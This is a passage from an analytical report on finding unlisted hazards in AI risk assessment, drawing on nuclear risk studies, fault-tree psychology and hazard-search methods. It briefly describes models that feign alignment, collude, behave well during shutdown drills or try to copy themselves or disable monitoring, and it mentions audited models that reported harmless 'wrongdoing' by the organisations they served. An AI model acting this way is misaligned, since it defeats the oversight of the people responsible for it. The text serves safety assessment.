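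The same tracing shows which overseers could catch something outside the list. An assessor can ask each one who decided what it checks, and what it may do with a finding that fits no heading. An auditor comparing a company's conduct with the company's own framework has no place to report such a finding. A regulator working from California's definition of catastrophic risk has little more freedom to act on one. Under the EU Code's broader duty, an official can reasonably ask developers what other risks they found. A government institute can usually change its research programme without new legislation, unless ministers have tied it to named risks.

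A developer's own staff are most likely to come across an unlisted hazard by accident, because they watch the model in training, use it every day and read customer complaints. Outside evaluators who work inside the laboratory see some of this too. Whether their access lowers m_U depends on such things as whether their contracts let them report problems they were not hired to study, and whether anyone has to respond. Permission to look is weak evidence of a lower m_U. A dated case in which an overseer raised an off-list problem and the developer changed its plans is much stronger evidence, and without one an assessor should leave m_U close to 1.

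### Whether operating records already include unmodelled causes

A nuclear analyst might object that the u·m_U term double-counts unmodelled causes, because the beta factor already allows for them. Analysts estimate beta factors from operating records, and they can count the times two pumps failed together without having foreseen why. If a contractor packed both pumps with the wrong grease, the double failure would be in the records and would raise β, even if no fault tree included grease as a cause.

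The objection is right about causes that have occurred, and this is one of the method's attractions. The usual estimates combine all causes. *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method* (Wishart, Kiper and Beckton, 2026) examines a newer approach that includes failure causes explicitly to make the estimates more accurate. Such a model can help a plant manager choose a remedy, but a count that is not divided by cause has an advantage for causes that analysts have not identified.

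Failure counts leave out any cause that has not yet produced a failure. The NRC figures published in 2022 are based on failures from 2006 to 2020, when about a hundred American reactors were running, for a total of roughly 1,500 reactor-years. A shared cause that strikes once in 10,000 reactor-years had about a one-in-seven chance of appearing in that record. The NRC wants to keep core damage below that same frequency, so a cause capable of undermining a plant's safety case could easily be missing from the record.

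The record also drops older events over time. Earlier editions used data from 1985 onwards, then from 1991, then from 1997. Ma and Kvarfordt explain that shared failures were much more common in the early years, so old data would overstate the present rate. Dropping the old data is sensible for wear, poor maintenance and other ordinary problems that the industry has learned to control, but it also removes the evidence of any rare cause that appeared once, in 1993 for example, and has not recurred.

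One correction in the 2022 revision shows how much an estimate can change when there is almost no record. Many reactors have a steam-driven pump in the auxiliary feedwater system, which supplies water to the steam generators when the main supply fails. The first version of the figures included plants with only one such pump, where a shared failure is impossible. Ma and Kvarfordt removed those plants, which left five reactors. Together, these had no shared failures and at most one independent failure in fifteen years. No new pump failures had been observed, but the estimated fraction of failures to start that would disable both pumps of a pair rose from 0.0057 to 0.0205.

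The higher figure is the analysts' generic starting value, which comes from experience with many kinds of component. It allows for a failure that these particular pumps have never had, so the objection is still partly right. But the size of that allowance is based on other reactor equipment, which is a fair guide to a steam-driven pump and would be a poor one to a machine that doesn't closely resemble anything in the record.

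AI systems are much nearer to the second case. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that AI systems can have failure paths that appear in none of the analysts' event diagrams, and that developers can change a system's behaviour by retraining it or releasing a new version. Analysts can pool the failures of pumps installed in 2006 and 2020 because the pumps are similar enough, but when a model has a capability that no earlier model had, there is no operating history for that capability. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore put likelihoods into broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, rather than giving precise probabilities.

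Records of overseers' mistakes are also limited because they can include a missed hazard only after someone has recognised it. If overseers kept such records, and the records included hazards that had been on no list at the time, an assessor who used them to estimate β would have to reduce u to avoid counting those hazards twice. The remaining u would then represent hazards still unrecognised, on which the records would contain no data.

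Giving β a wider range of possible values does not help either. An analyst who replaces "0.1" with "somewhere between 0.01 and 0.3" has been more honest about the number, but it still applies to the same hazards. Drouin and colleagues assess completeness and parameter uncertainty in separate stages of their procedure.

### Shared weaknesses among alignment techniques

Researchers can reason about joint failure from how safety methods work, even without failure records. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) did this for seven alignment techniques, which are methods intended to make an AI system behave safely. They studied ways of building models rather than bodies that inspect them, but the same logic of joint failure applies. Ten techniques that each fail one time in ten would all fail together once in ten billion times if their failures were independent,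 but one time in ten if their failures coincided perfectly.

Dung and Mai used theory and published experiments to assess which techniques would fail under each of seven conditions. The conditions included sudden jumps in capability, models that pretend to share their developers' aims, collusion between AI systems, and models that learn good behaviour in training but do not carry it over to new situations.

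The three techniques that developers can adopt most easily share almost all their weaknesses. These are training on human ratings, training on ratings by another AI system, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. All three fit into the standard way of building a language model, in which a company first trains the model on a huge body of text and then adjusts its behaviour. Six of the seven techniques could fail because good behaviour might not carry over to new situations. The exception is Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. Companies are unlikely to choose it because it would probably be less capable than ordinary models for some time.

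Dung and Mai call the analysis exploratory, and it should carry limited weight. They deliberately chose general conditions that were likely to affect many techniques, so some of the overlap comes from that choice. A mark in their table means that a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing under a given condition. Two techniques with the same mark could still fail on different occasions, so the table does not give a value for β. Some judgments are also unsettled. In one technique, a person breaks a hard task into easier pieces for AI systems. According to the table, this technique is not exposed to the danger from models that pretend to share their developers' aims, but according to the text, it is.

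They also acknowledge that the seven conditions are not exhaustive. The table can show that two techniques share a known weakness, but it has no column for a weakness nobody has thought of. If two techniques have different marks in the existing columns, there is some reason to hope they would also differ in the missing one, because they work by different means. There is little reason to hope for this when overseers use different methods but the same list of hazards, since none of them would be testing for the missing hazard.

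Dung and Mai say that researchers should often prefer a technique with unusual weaknesses to one that fails less often but fails when the others do, and this advice applies well to choosing overseers. In the worked example, adding a fourth overseer as good as the first three lowered the total from 0.110 to 0.109. If the fourth instead ignored every listed hazard but caught one in five of the unlisted ones, the total would fall to 0.090. Such an overseer would look like a poor appointment, yet on these numbers would reduce the total by more than thirty times as much.

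### Categories defined by effect

Some headings on the overseers' lists name a cause of harm and others name an effect. "Biological weapons" names a particular route to mass death, while "loss of control" means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, for whatever reason. A defender of the present lists can therefore argue that they cover more than they seem to, because an unforeseen route that ends in loss of control still falls under that heading.

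Nuclear analysts already use a category defined by its effect. A reactor PRA starts from core damage, but the analysts can still include only the causes they think of. A thermometer in the core, by contrast, registers overheating whether the cause was a broken pipe, a blocked filter or something that appears in no fault tree. A category defined by its effect catches unforeseen causes when somebody measures the effect itself, or a condition that must arise before the effect can occur.

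Most tests before release examine particular routes to loss of control. For example, an evaluator might tell a model that it will be replaced next week and watch whether it tries to copy itself elsewhere or switch off its monitoring. This is a good test of those two routes. But suppose an electricity company lets a model take over more and more of its switching decisions, until none of the remaining staff can run the grid without it. Nobody can then safely turn the model off, which meets the definition of loss of control, even though the model has never resisted anyone and would pass the evaluator's test every time.

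If the company held a shutdown drill one night each month, switching the model off and trying to carry on, the drill would expose the missing skills. It would also expose a model that resisted shutdown, or a forgotten dependency in some other program, even if nobody had predicted the problem. The drill lowers m_U for routes like these.

Drills have limits too. The company has to hold them in conditions close to real use, and often enough to notice a slow decline. They help only if the effect appears while people can still reverse it, which rules out a disaster that arrives all at once. A model that pretends to share its developers' aims could behave perfectly during the drill. Drills, like proofs, also cover only what their authors chose to check. Dung and Mai point out that even a mathematical proof of safety can permit a catastrophe if its formal definition of safety is too narrow.

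The gain is also smaller than the heading suggests, because not every unlisted hazard leads to a loss of control. If s is the part of the unlisted risk that passes through the effect, and m_E is the chance that the tests for the effect miss it, then

m_U = 1 − s·(1 − m_E)

Suppose that half of the unlisted risk involves loss of control. Broad tests that miss loss of control 40 percent of the time lower m_U to 0.7 and the total in the worked example to 0.080, while narrow tests that miss it 90 percent of the time lower them only to 0.95 and 0.105. Even tests that never miss it would only halve m_U, because they would not detect the other half of the unlisted risk, which would include any successor to the hospital model with its subtly wrong doses.

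When a hazard category is defined by its effect, such as loss of control, an assessor should record what the overseer measures, under what conditions and how often. If the overseer tests only for replication and sabotage, it should get credit for only those tests, even if the report calls the result a finding on loss of control.

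## Searching for hazards that nobody has listed

A natural first step in finding unlisted hazards is to ask experienced people what is missing from an existing list. Psychologists have found that people are poor at noticing such gaps.

### What people notice when branches are missing

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, asked people about a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start. One group of students saw a full diagram, with six named branches and a seventh for "all other problems". Two other groups saw diagrams that were each missing three of the named branches. Everyone imagined 100 trips delayed by a car that would not start, and estimated how many of the delays each branch caused. The instructions warned that the named categories "probably don't cover all possibilities". *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the instructions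 and the average answers.

| Branch | Full diagram (93 people) | First pruned diagram (29) | Second pruned diagram (26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | – |
| Starting system | 19.5% | – | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | – |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | – | 34.3% |
| Other engine problems | 7.6% | 11.6% | – |
| Mischief | 5.1% | – | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
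| What "all other problems" should have been | – | 46.8% | 61.1% |

The bottom row adds the missing branches to the 7.8 percent that people gave to "all other problems" when they saw the full diagram. The branches missing from the first pruned diagram accounted for 39 percentage points. Only about 6 of those points went to "all other problems", and the rest went to the branches still shown. In a second study, people who saw a pruned diagram also judged starting failure less likely overall. A board that reads a short list of AI risks may therefore give too little weight to the missing risks and underestimate the total risk.

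The researchers repeated the test with car mechanics who had about 15 years' experience on average. Mechanics who saw the first pruned diagram gave 21.5 percent to "all other problems" when they should have given 44.1 percent. Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to what was missing as ordinary people. The mechanics did a little better than that suggests, moving about 40 percent of the missing weight into "all other problems" compared with the students' 16 percent, but there were only 29 mechanics in the two groups. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports a similar pattern in a later experiment, in which people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still did not adjust fully.

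How a list groups hazards also matters. Fischhoff and colleagues found that a branch seemed more important when they divided it in two. Splitting "CBRN" into four kinds of weapon while leaving manipulation as a single row could therefore change how serious each looks, even without new evidence about either.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for the effect. The first was availability, meaning that people judge how likely a cause is by how easily it comes to mind, and a diagram brings its own branches to mind. The second was ambiguity about which branch a cause belongs to. The third was credibility, the assumption that whoever drew the diagram would have included everything important. To separate these explanations, they varied the credibility of the cover story, watched people generate causes, and watched them sort causes into categories.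 They found that availability was a broad threat to such estimates, that ambiguity made the estimates worse where the designers could not remove it, and that credibility explained none of the effect.

If credibility is not the problem, a disclaimer that the list may be incomplete will probably do little. It is better to have people write down hazards before they see anyone's list, and to have them describe each hazard as a specific accident so that nobody has to guess what a heading covers. Even that may not be enough for AI. The students had failed to recall things like a faulty ignition, which any driver would recognise. Nobody can recall an AI hazard that nobody has yet recognised, so a search also needs some method for working out new ones.

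### Seven teams and one ammonia plant

A team that draws its own diagram avoids inheriting another team's gaps but may still leave the same ones. European researchers examined this in the ASSURANCE project (1998 to 2001). In *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments*, Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues (2002) report how seven teams, including consultants, research institutes and a British regulator, analysed the same ammonia store. The plant had a refrigerated tank for 15,000 tonnes, ten smaller pressurised tanks, a ship terminal, a pipeline and a loading station for trucks. All the teams had the same documents and visited the site together.

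The teams used different search methods, often several at once. The scenarios they selected differed substantially in detail, but every team identified the most important events. This is only partly reassuring, because ammonia storage is an old technology with well-known dangers, and the comparison could not have revealed a hazard that all seven teams missed. Lauridsen and colleagues also warn in a footnote that the agreement concerns the scenarios most relevant to the calculated risk, and that extending it to accident prevention would be misleading because the search techniques differ greatly in their ability to identify hazards.

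The teams then estimated frequencies for an agreed set of scenarios taken from one team's list. For a broken connection between a truck and its unloading arm, the estimates ranged from about once in 480 years to once in nearly seven million years, a factor of 14,000. Different failure data explained part of this. The teams had also counted different causes of failure, so some of the apparent disagreement over numbers came from incompleteness in each team's model. Estimates of consequences varied too. After the rupture of a ship's tank, ammonia would fall to a given concentration at 65 metres by one calculation and at 10 kilometres by another.

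Despite these differences, six of the teams ranked the scenarios in much the same order, and all six agreed that the complete rupture of a truck's tank was the least likely. The seventh team counted how many barriers would have to fail before each accident could happen, and by that method ranked the rupture among the most likely. Lauridsen and colleagues reasonably object that counting barriers ignores how strong each barrier is. Still, the case shows how much agreement among teams can depend on a shared method.

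In one exercise on the reliability of engineered systems, each team's stated margin of error was much narrower than the spread between the teams' estimates. An overseer can use separate teams to collect scenarios, but it should therefore put little trust in any one team's estimate of how often those scenarios will occur.

### Three search methods on one hospital system

Suppose the hospital model that gives subtly wrong advice about doses reads a patient's record and recommends a dose, which a pharmacist then approves or corrects. Every month the supplier retrains the model on the pharmacists' corrections and sends the new version to several thousand hospitals.

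To build a **master logic diagram**, analysts work backwards from a harm, here "drug treatment injures many patients". They write it at the top and split it into cases that together cover every possibility: patients received the wrong treatment, the right one too late, or none. They then split each case again. The wrong treatment could come from a bad recommendation that the pharmacist approved, or from a good one that somebody changed. The analysts stop when they reach events specific enough to test or prevent.

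Splitting this way gives the diagram a box for a type of accident before anyone has thought of its cause. A team that worried only about medical accuracy might never consider patients who receive nothing. Once the diagram has a box for them, somebody has to fill it, and may notice that one faulty update could stop recommendations in every hospital on the same morning, when few pharmacists are used to working without them. The weak point is the harm at the top, because if the analysts choose one that is too narrow, every box below it will be too narrow as well.

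**Guideword review.** The usual form is the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, which comes from the chemical industry. Analysts take a drawing of the system and go through it one connection at a time. For each connection they state what should happen, then apply a fixed set of guidewords, such as "no", "more" and "reverse", to imagine how it could go differently. For each deviation they ask what could cause it, what would follow, and what would stop it. Applied to the link that carries pharmacists' corrections back to the supplier, the review might produce this:

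| Guideword | Deviation | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| No | Corrections stop arriving | The supplier takes the silence for agreement |
| More | One hospital chain sends most of the corrections | The model learns doses that suit that chain's patients |
| Late | Corrections miss the monthly retraining | A known error goes out to every hospital again |
| Reverse | Pharmacists change their own habits to match the model | The supplier retrains the model on its own earlier advice |
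| Other than | Pharmacists reduce doses because a drug is scarce | The model learns the reduced dose as the correct one |

The last row is the least obvious. Every pharmacist acts sensibly, the data arrive intact, and the model learns what the supplier intended, yet thousands of hospitals go on giving too little of the drug after the shortage ends. Guideword review is slow, however, and it can only examine connections that appear on the drawing. It also tends to consider deviations one at a time, so it can miss an accident that requires two together.

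**System-theoretic process analysis (STPA).** Nancy Leveson of MIT developed this method for accidents in which people and machines control one another badly, whether or not any part breaks. Gregorian and Yoo (2021), in *A System-Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis*, an MIT thesis that Leveson supervised, apply its four steps to a future military helicopter. For the hospital system the steps would go as follows:

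1. Define the purpose of the analysis by naming the losses to prevent, in this case widespread injury to patients.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who can change whose behaviour and what information each of them gets. The pharmacist controls the dose, the hospital manager controls the pharmacist's workload, and the supplier controls the model.
3. Identify unsafe control actions. These include failing to act when action is needed, acting when it is dangerous, acting at the wrong time, and stopping too soon or too late. One example is the supplier relaxing its checks on new versions although the model still makes serious mistakes.
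4. Identify loss scenarios by asking why somebody sensible would do that. The supplier might see corrections falling month after month and conclude that the model has improved. In fact, hospital managers have doubled the pharmacists' workload because the model seemed reliable, and the pharmacists now approve recommendations without reading them.

Gregorian and Yoo argue that traditional assessments concentrate on component failures and overlook hazards that nobody can quantify. The hospital scenario fits their argument, since nothing in it has broken. STPA does not produce probabilities. This matters little while a team is still searching for hazards, but the method can produce long lists of scenarios, and somebody then has to decide which ones deserve more work. Gregorian and Yoo rank theirs by how effective the planned precautions would be. Touzet and colleagues include STPA among the classical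 techniques they adapt to advanced AI.

There are few good measurements of which method finds more hazards. Lauridsen and colleagues do not count hazards by method, and the detailed reports of the seven teams are not public. Gregorian and Yoo compare only two ways of ranking STPA results. The argument for using several methods therefore rests mainly on how they work. In the hospital example, the diagram led to the missing treatment, the guidewords to the drug shortage, and STPA to the overworked pharmacists. A clever analyst could have found any of these hazards with any of the methods, but each method made a different one easy to find.

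### Reactors with little operating experience

Nuclear analysts have the same difficulty with reactors cooled by molten salt, helium or liquid sodium. For conventional reactors, which are cooled by ordinary water, they can start with decades of recorded events. The newer designs have far fewer recorded events, and some of the events recorded at conventional reactors cannot happen in them.

The American standard for PRAs of these non-light-water reactors therefore requires a systematic search for initiating events specific to the design. Two engineering societies published the standard in 2021, and the NRC endorsed it for trial use the following year. The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards has urged designers of novel reactors to search for hazards without preconceptions. Analysts still consult experience from similar plants, but they cannot use an inherited list instead of searching.

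The endpoint of the analysis may have to change too. In some molten-salt reactors the fuel is already liquid, so "core damage" no longer describes the accident that matters, and analysts look instead at releases of radioactive material. An AI overseer can make the mistake of copying an unsuitable endpoint along with a list of hazards. For example, "helps a novice make a weapon" is a sensible endpoint for a model that answers questions, but it has little to do with a model that sets doses in thousands of hospitals.

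The reactor rules also suggest that an AI developer needs a new search when it gives a model a new capability or connects the model to a new kind of work. A routine update that leaves the model's abilities and users unchanged may need only a check of the previous search.

### What the methods built for AI have found

Wisakanto and colleagues criticise assessments that test a few commonly cited hazards and never examine the wider set of routes to harm. They propose an aspect-oriented hazard analysis, in which assessors go through the features of an AI system one by one and ask what each could lead to. PRA for AI's *A Taxonomy for More Comprehensive AI Hazard Identification* divides the analysis into four categories. Three describe the system: its capabilities, its specialist knowledge, and its "affordances", such as the tools and access people give it. The fourth covers where harm would finally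 appear, from a person's body to the global biosphere.

Assessors can work forwards from a feature or backwards from a harm. For the hospital system, they might pair the feature "cognitive offloading" with harm to "societal infrastructure and institutions", and ask what happens to pharmacies when nobody there calculates doses any more. The taxonomy lists 18 areas of impact, so assessors would have 18 questions to ask about even one feature. Most of the answers will be uninteresting, but those questions take little time.

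The public version of the taxonomy goes down to these features and areas. PRA for AI says that examples of specific hazards are expected later. For now, the taxonomy is better treated as a set of prompts than as evidence that the method finds hazards others miss. Its features also had to be chosen by people, so the table would offer no starting point for finding a hazard that came from a property of AI systems nobody has named.

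Red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses, can also be open-ended, with testers choosing what harm to look for. In 2022 Anthropic published nearly 39,000 attempts by paid members of the public to make its early models behave badly. The results ranged from offensive language to subtler unethical advice, and most were familiar kinds of harm. The fault-tree experiments would lead one to expect this, because a tester with a chat window and a short session tries the bad behaviour that comes most easily to mind. One person in one conversation also cannot see a hazard that arises only when thousands of hospitals use the same model.

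Open-ended testing has been better at finding new behaviour when researchers gave the models no particular task. In 2025 Anthropic let copies of its Claude Opus 4 model talk to each other freely, and the conversations often drifted towards gratitude and spiritual themes. Anthropic had not deliberately trained the model to do this, and the behaviour would be hard to place under any heading in the overseers' lists. It did no obvious harm, so somebody would still have to work out how it could lead to an accident before calling it an unlisted hazard.

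Automated behavioural audits make this kind of exploration much less laborious. Anthropic released one such tool, Petri, in October 2025 and expanded it in January 2026. A person writes a short instruction describing a situation, one AI model plays it out with the model under test over many turns, and another scores the transcript. In the first trial, researchers used 111 instructions on 14 models. Some of the models tried to report wrongdoing by the imaginary organisations they worked for, which was already a known behaviour. It was less predictable that they would occasionally do so when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets.

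Such a discovery still depends partly on whoever wrote the instructions and the scoring headings. Petri can try many variations on a situation and flag odd behaviour in any of them, but it would be unlikely to find the drug shortage, because no single transcript would look wrong. An overseer could ask for a simulated year of shortages and retraining, but only after someone had thought of that scenario.

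The EU Code makes the search a legal compliance task. A developer lists the risks that its model could pose, considers their nature and sources, and decides which are systemic. It then adds the Code's four specified risks regardless of the result and develops scenarios for each systemic risk. The Code also calls for open-ended testing to identify unexpected behaviour and, as Touzet and colleagues note, explicitly calls for risk modelling. These steps are sensible, but a single team can carry them out knowing the four specified risks from the start, which puts it in much the same position as the people with the pruned diagram. OpenAI's public framework gives no example of the process adding a fifth risk.

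Judging by this record, the AI methods have been better at finding new behaviour and new routes to familiar harms than at finding new categories of catastrophe. This could be because the categories are nearly complete, or equally because most of the effort has gone into examining models, while some of the missing hazards lie in how people use them.

### A procedure for the search

An overseer could combine these methods as follows.

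1. A coordinator writes a plain description of the AI system: what it does, who uses it, what it connects to and how people change it. The description mentions no risk categories.
2. The coordinator appoints at least three teams with different starting points. One starts from harms and draws a master logic diagram, one applies guidewords to the design, and one uses STPA on the organisations around the system. A fourth can explore the model itself with no assigned target.
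3. The teams work apart and without any existing list. They write each hazard as a short story that includes what starts it, why nobody stops it, and who gets hurt.
4. Every team hands in its scenarios before seeing anyone else's, and the coordinator records who found what. (The overlap between teams can later help to estimate how much remains unfound.)
5. The coordinator pools the scenarios, merging two only if they follow the same causal path. The teams then meet to look for variations and combinations.
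6. Only now does anyone bring out the overseers' lists and the academic catalogues. The teams mark each scenario as covered, omitted or unlisted.
7. A new team repeats the search, and the coordinator applies the stopping rule.

Step 3 is only partly achievable, because most people who work on AI safety know the usual categories by heart. Who takes part therefore matters as much as the method. A hospital pharmacist who has lived through drug shortages might think of that scenario in the first hour, while a team of machine-learning researchers might never think of it. The teams need such people as full members, because someone who only reviews the draft will be looking at a pruned diagram.

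Past accidents are useful prompts at step 6, when they can no longer narrow the first search. Slovic and colleagues collected six ways in which experts had overlooked paths to disaster. Each suggests a question about the hospital system:

| What experts overlooked | Past case | Question for the hospital system |
|---|---|---|
| How people make errors with machines | Operators at Three Mile Island misread the reactor's problems | Could a pharmacist misread an unusual recommendation as a routine one? |
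| The limits of current science | DDT came into wide use before scientists considered its side effects | Which long-term effects of the doses has nobody studied? |
| How the whole system works together | Loss of pressure in a DC-10's cargo hold could destroy its flight controls | What else stops working if the model does? |
| Slow, cumulative damage | Scientists were slow to discover what acid rain did to ecosystems | Would anyone notice a dose that drifts by one percent a month? |
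| How people respond to protection | Dams and levees encouraged building on flood plains | Will hospitals cut staff because the model seems safe? |
| Failures that disable several safeguards | One fire at Browns Ferry damaged all five emergency cooling systems | Do the backup checks use the same model? |

A team's feeling that it has found every hazard is a poor reason to stop searching. Slovic and colleagues describe a test in which seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could be built before the clay beneath it gave way. Each gave a range meant to have a 50 percent chance of containing the answer, but none of the ranges contained it.

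A better rule is to stop after a fixed number of rounds in a row, each by a new team, have produced no new scenario above an agreed level of harm. The coordinator should set both the number and the level before the search begins. Two blank rounds are weak evidence. If each new round still has an even chance of finding something serious, two in a row will find nothing one time in four, and five in a row one time in 32. Five rounds may be too expensive for a minor product, but five seems a reasonable minimum for a model that thousands of hospitals will rely on.

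The arithmetic assumes that the teams are independent. Five teams of similar people using the same method provide evidence closer to that of one blank round than five. The rule is for deciding when to stop this search, and a major change to the system would still require another search.

### How to recognise a failed search

The most common warning sign is that every team returns the familiar categories. This could mean that nothing else serious exists or that the teams remembered the lists. The headings are the same in either case, but the scenarios usually show which explanation is right. If a team submits "manipulation" and three general sentences about elections, it has probably recalled a heading. If it describes a particular chain of events that nobody had written down and that happens to end in manipulation, it has searched properly, and the existing category has passed a real test.

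A coordinator can also lose discoveries while pooling them. The shortage scenario could easily be filed under "reliability" or "data quality", and then nobody would know it had been a new idea. Counting the distinct causal paths before and after pooling helps to catch this. If 60 paths have been reduced to the same four headings the overseers already had, the coordinator needs to pool them again.

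Another sign is that all the scenarios begin with the same kind of event. Security specialists may start every scenario with an attacker, and alignment researchers with a model pursuing its own goal. An assessor can check for this in a few minutes by sorting the scenarios by their first event. If nearly all of them start with a malicious user, the next team should include people who have seen ordinary organisations fail even though everyone meant well.

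The coordinator can test the teams more directly by giving them a system that had an accident they don't know about. For example, the coordinator could give people who have never read about aircraft a description of the DC-10 as its designers understood it. If no team asks what happens to the controls when the cargo hold loses pressure, the coordinator has found a possible weakness in the teams or the method before relying on either. The test takes perhaps a day and is one of the few ways to check a search against a hazard known to be real.

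## How much earlier nuclear and space risk assessments left out

Analysts in the nuclear and space industries estimated how often serious accidents would happen, and operators then ran the systems for decades. This record allows a much larger test than a single old accident does. Comparing the estimates with the actual accidents gives only a rough measure of what the estimates left out, because the accidents are few and analysts disagree about their causes.

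### How the Reactor Safety Study handled completeness

The first detailed PRA of nuclear plants was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), often called WASH-1400. Norman Rasmussen of MIT directed about 60 people for three years, at a cost of about $4 million. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* reports that before the work began, Stephen Hanauer of the Atomic Energy Commission, which first sponsored the study, asked, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

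Rasmussen's team put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. The team needed event trees and fault trees to reach such a low figure, because operating experience alone could not support it. American reactors of the types in the study had run for some 200 reactor-years without a melt, which rules out, with 95 percent confidence, only rates above about one in 67 per reactor per year.

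The study's summary addresses how anyone could know that the team had considered every accident. Part of the answer was that the team had drawn on more than 20 years of reactor safety analysis, added failures that nobody had analysed before, and screened thousands of accident paths. The other part was an argument from physics: the team had identified every significant store of radioactivity at a plant, a large release could happen only if fuel melted, and engineers understood the processes that could melt it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission conceded that there was "no way of proving" completeness, but thought it unlikely that the team had overlooked an accident that would significantly change the overall risk.

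Analysts can use the argument from physics to decide where to look, but it does not give them every way a plant can lose cooling, or how often each will happen. For example, the team judged a rupture of the steel reactor vessel so unlikely that it added nothing to the overall risk. Nine years later, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA) Reference Document* listed pressurised thermal shock, in which cold water could crack a hot vessel under pressure, as an issue that needed attention, although earlier analysts had not considered it important.

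### What the Lewis committee concluded

The study met fierce criticism, and in 1977 the NRC set up a group of seven reviewers under the physicist Harold Lewis. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) endorsed the method but could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low. They were certain only that the stated margin of error, a factor of five either way, was too narrow. The study's weak treatment of common-cause failures probably lowered the figure, while its failure to give operators credit for improvising during an accident raised it.

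The reviewers wrote that no set of trees can be complete in a mathematical sense, and that analysts should instead show, with reasonable assurance, that they have left out only small contributions to risk. They called an omission significant if it would at least double the overall risk. They asked whether Rasmussen's team had known enough engineering to write down every significant accident, and whether it had discarded too many of the accidents it did write down.

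The reviewers had no reason to doubt the team's claim that the discarded accidents added little, but had not verified it. They disagreed about accidents the team had never identified. In three years nobody had found a new accident sequence that would double the estimated risk. Several hundred reactor-years of operation had also produced no recognised precursor of a major accident missing from the study, except possibly the Browns Ferry fire. Some reviewers concluded that unidentified accidents might multiply the risk by a small factor, but not by ten. Others had "a nagging uncertainty that something will turn up". Frank von Hippel doubted that analysts could ever show that the chance of a core melt in a system as complex as a reactor was well below the limit set by operating experience.

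Lewis and colleagues also pointed out that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was neglecting some of the study's best results. Rasmussen's team had found that small coolant leaks, operating disturbances and human errors contributed heavily to the risk, but the NRC's research and regulation did not adequately reflect this. In a policy statement dated 18 January 1979, ten weeks before the accident at Three Mile Island, the NRC withdrew any past endorsement of the study's executive summary (Hendrie, 1979). NRC staff then reviewed the regulatory actions that had cited the study and concluded that, with one or two exceptions, it had played no substantive part in them.

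### What four accidents revealed

In 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama was using a candle to look for air leaks when he set fire to the insulation around electrical cables. The fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems, and the operators used pumps meant for other purposes to keep the core covered with water. The fire happened between the draft and final versions of WASH-1400, so Rasmussen's team had time to analyse it. To estimate the chance that such a fire would melt the core, the team needed to know how long certain valves would keep working, which it estimated by fitting an assumed curve to a single observed failure time.

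The final study treated fires as a negligible part of the risk, but Lewis and colleagues were not convinced. By 1984 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had tentatively concluded that fires inside a plant were important, though much more so at some plants than at others. Engineers had always known that cables burn, so the hazard was underrated rather than unforeseen. The fire also showed the value of improvisation, which the study did not count as reducing risk.

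In 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and let coolant escape. The operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency water, and much of the core melted. According to Benjamin and colleagues, the accident became a core melt mainly because the control room lacked adequate diagnostic equipment. The 1975 estimate of the chance that emergency water would fail to reach the core left out this factor, so they do not count the accident as a known risk.

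The Nuclear Regulatory Commission read the Three Mile Island accident as support for the study, because disturbances, small leaks and human factors had dominated the calculated risk and all three were present in the accident. Both accounts are right, at different levels of detail. A reader in 1978 could have found this type of accident in the study, but not the reason it became so serious. Analysts knew that operators sometimes do the wrong thing but had mostly left such errors out, so "omitted" is the best label for what was missing.

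In 1986, operators at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine disabled safety systems during a test, and the reactor exploded. Benjamin and colleagues attribute the accident to wrong actions that existing risk analyses did not cover, which would make it an omitted hazard. In 1992, experts advising the International Atomic Energy Agency gave more weight to the reactor's design, partly because the control rods could briefly raise the power as they entered the core. Soviet specialists had seen that effect in another reactor in 1983 but had not corrected it at Chernobyl. On this account, the few people who knew about the hazard underrated it.

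In 2011, a tsunami flooded the backup power supplies at Japan's Fukushima plant, and three cores melted. The 1975 study had mentioned tsunamis but judged the risk negligible, assuming that designers would allow for the largest waves expected. In 2008, the plant's owner had calculated that waves could reach 15.7 metres at the site, where the defences allowed for 5.7. Benjamin and colleagues class the accident as a known risk. They acknowledge that others would call it underappreciated, but argue that one such accident could simply be extremely rare bad luck. That argument would be persuasive if the accident were the only evidence, but the owner's calculation also suggests that the risk was underestimated.

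| Accident | What the assessment missed | Best label | Other view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browns Ferry | One fire could disable several safety systems | Underrated | Possibly missing from the study altogether |
| Three Mile Island | Instruments could lead operators to cut back cooling | Omitted | The study had ranked its main ingredients highly |
| Chernobyl | Operators could drive an unstable reactor into danger | Omitted | Underrated, since specialists knew of the design fault |
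| Fukushima | A wave could exceed the defences and disable backup power | Underrated | A known risk that happened to strike |

None of the four was clearly an unlisted hazard. This doesn't prove that such hazards are rare, because investigators can nearly always find somebody afterwards who gave a warning. A hazard known to some experts can also be unknown to the people who need to know about it, as the control-rod effect was to the people running Chernobyl.

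### Counting core melts

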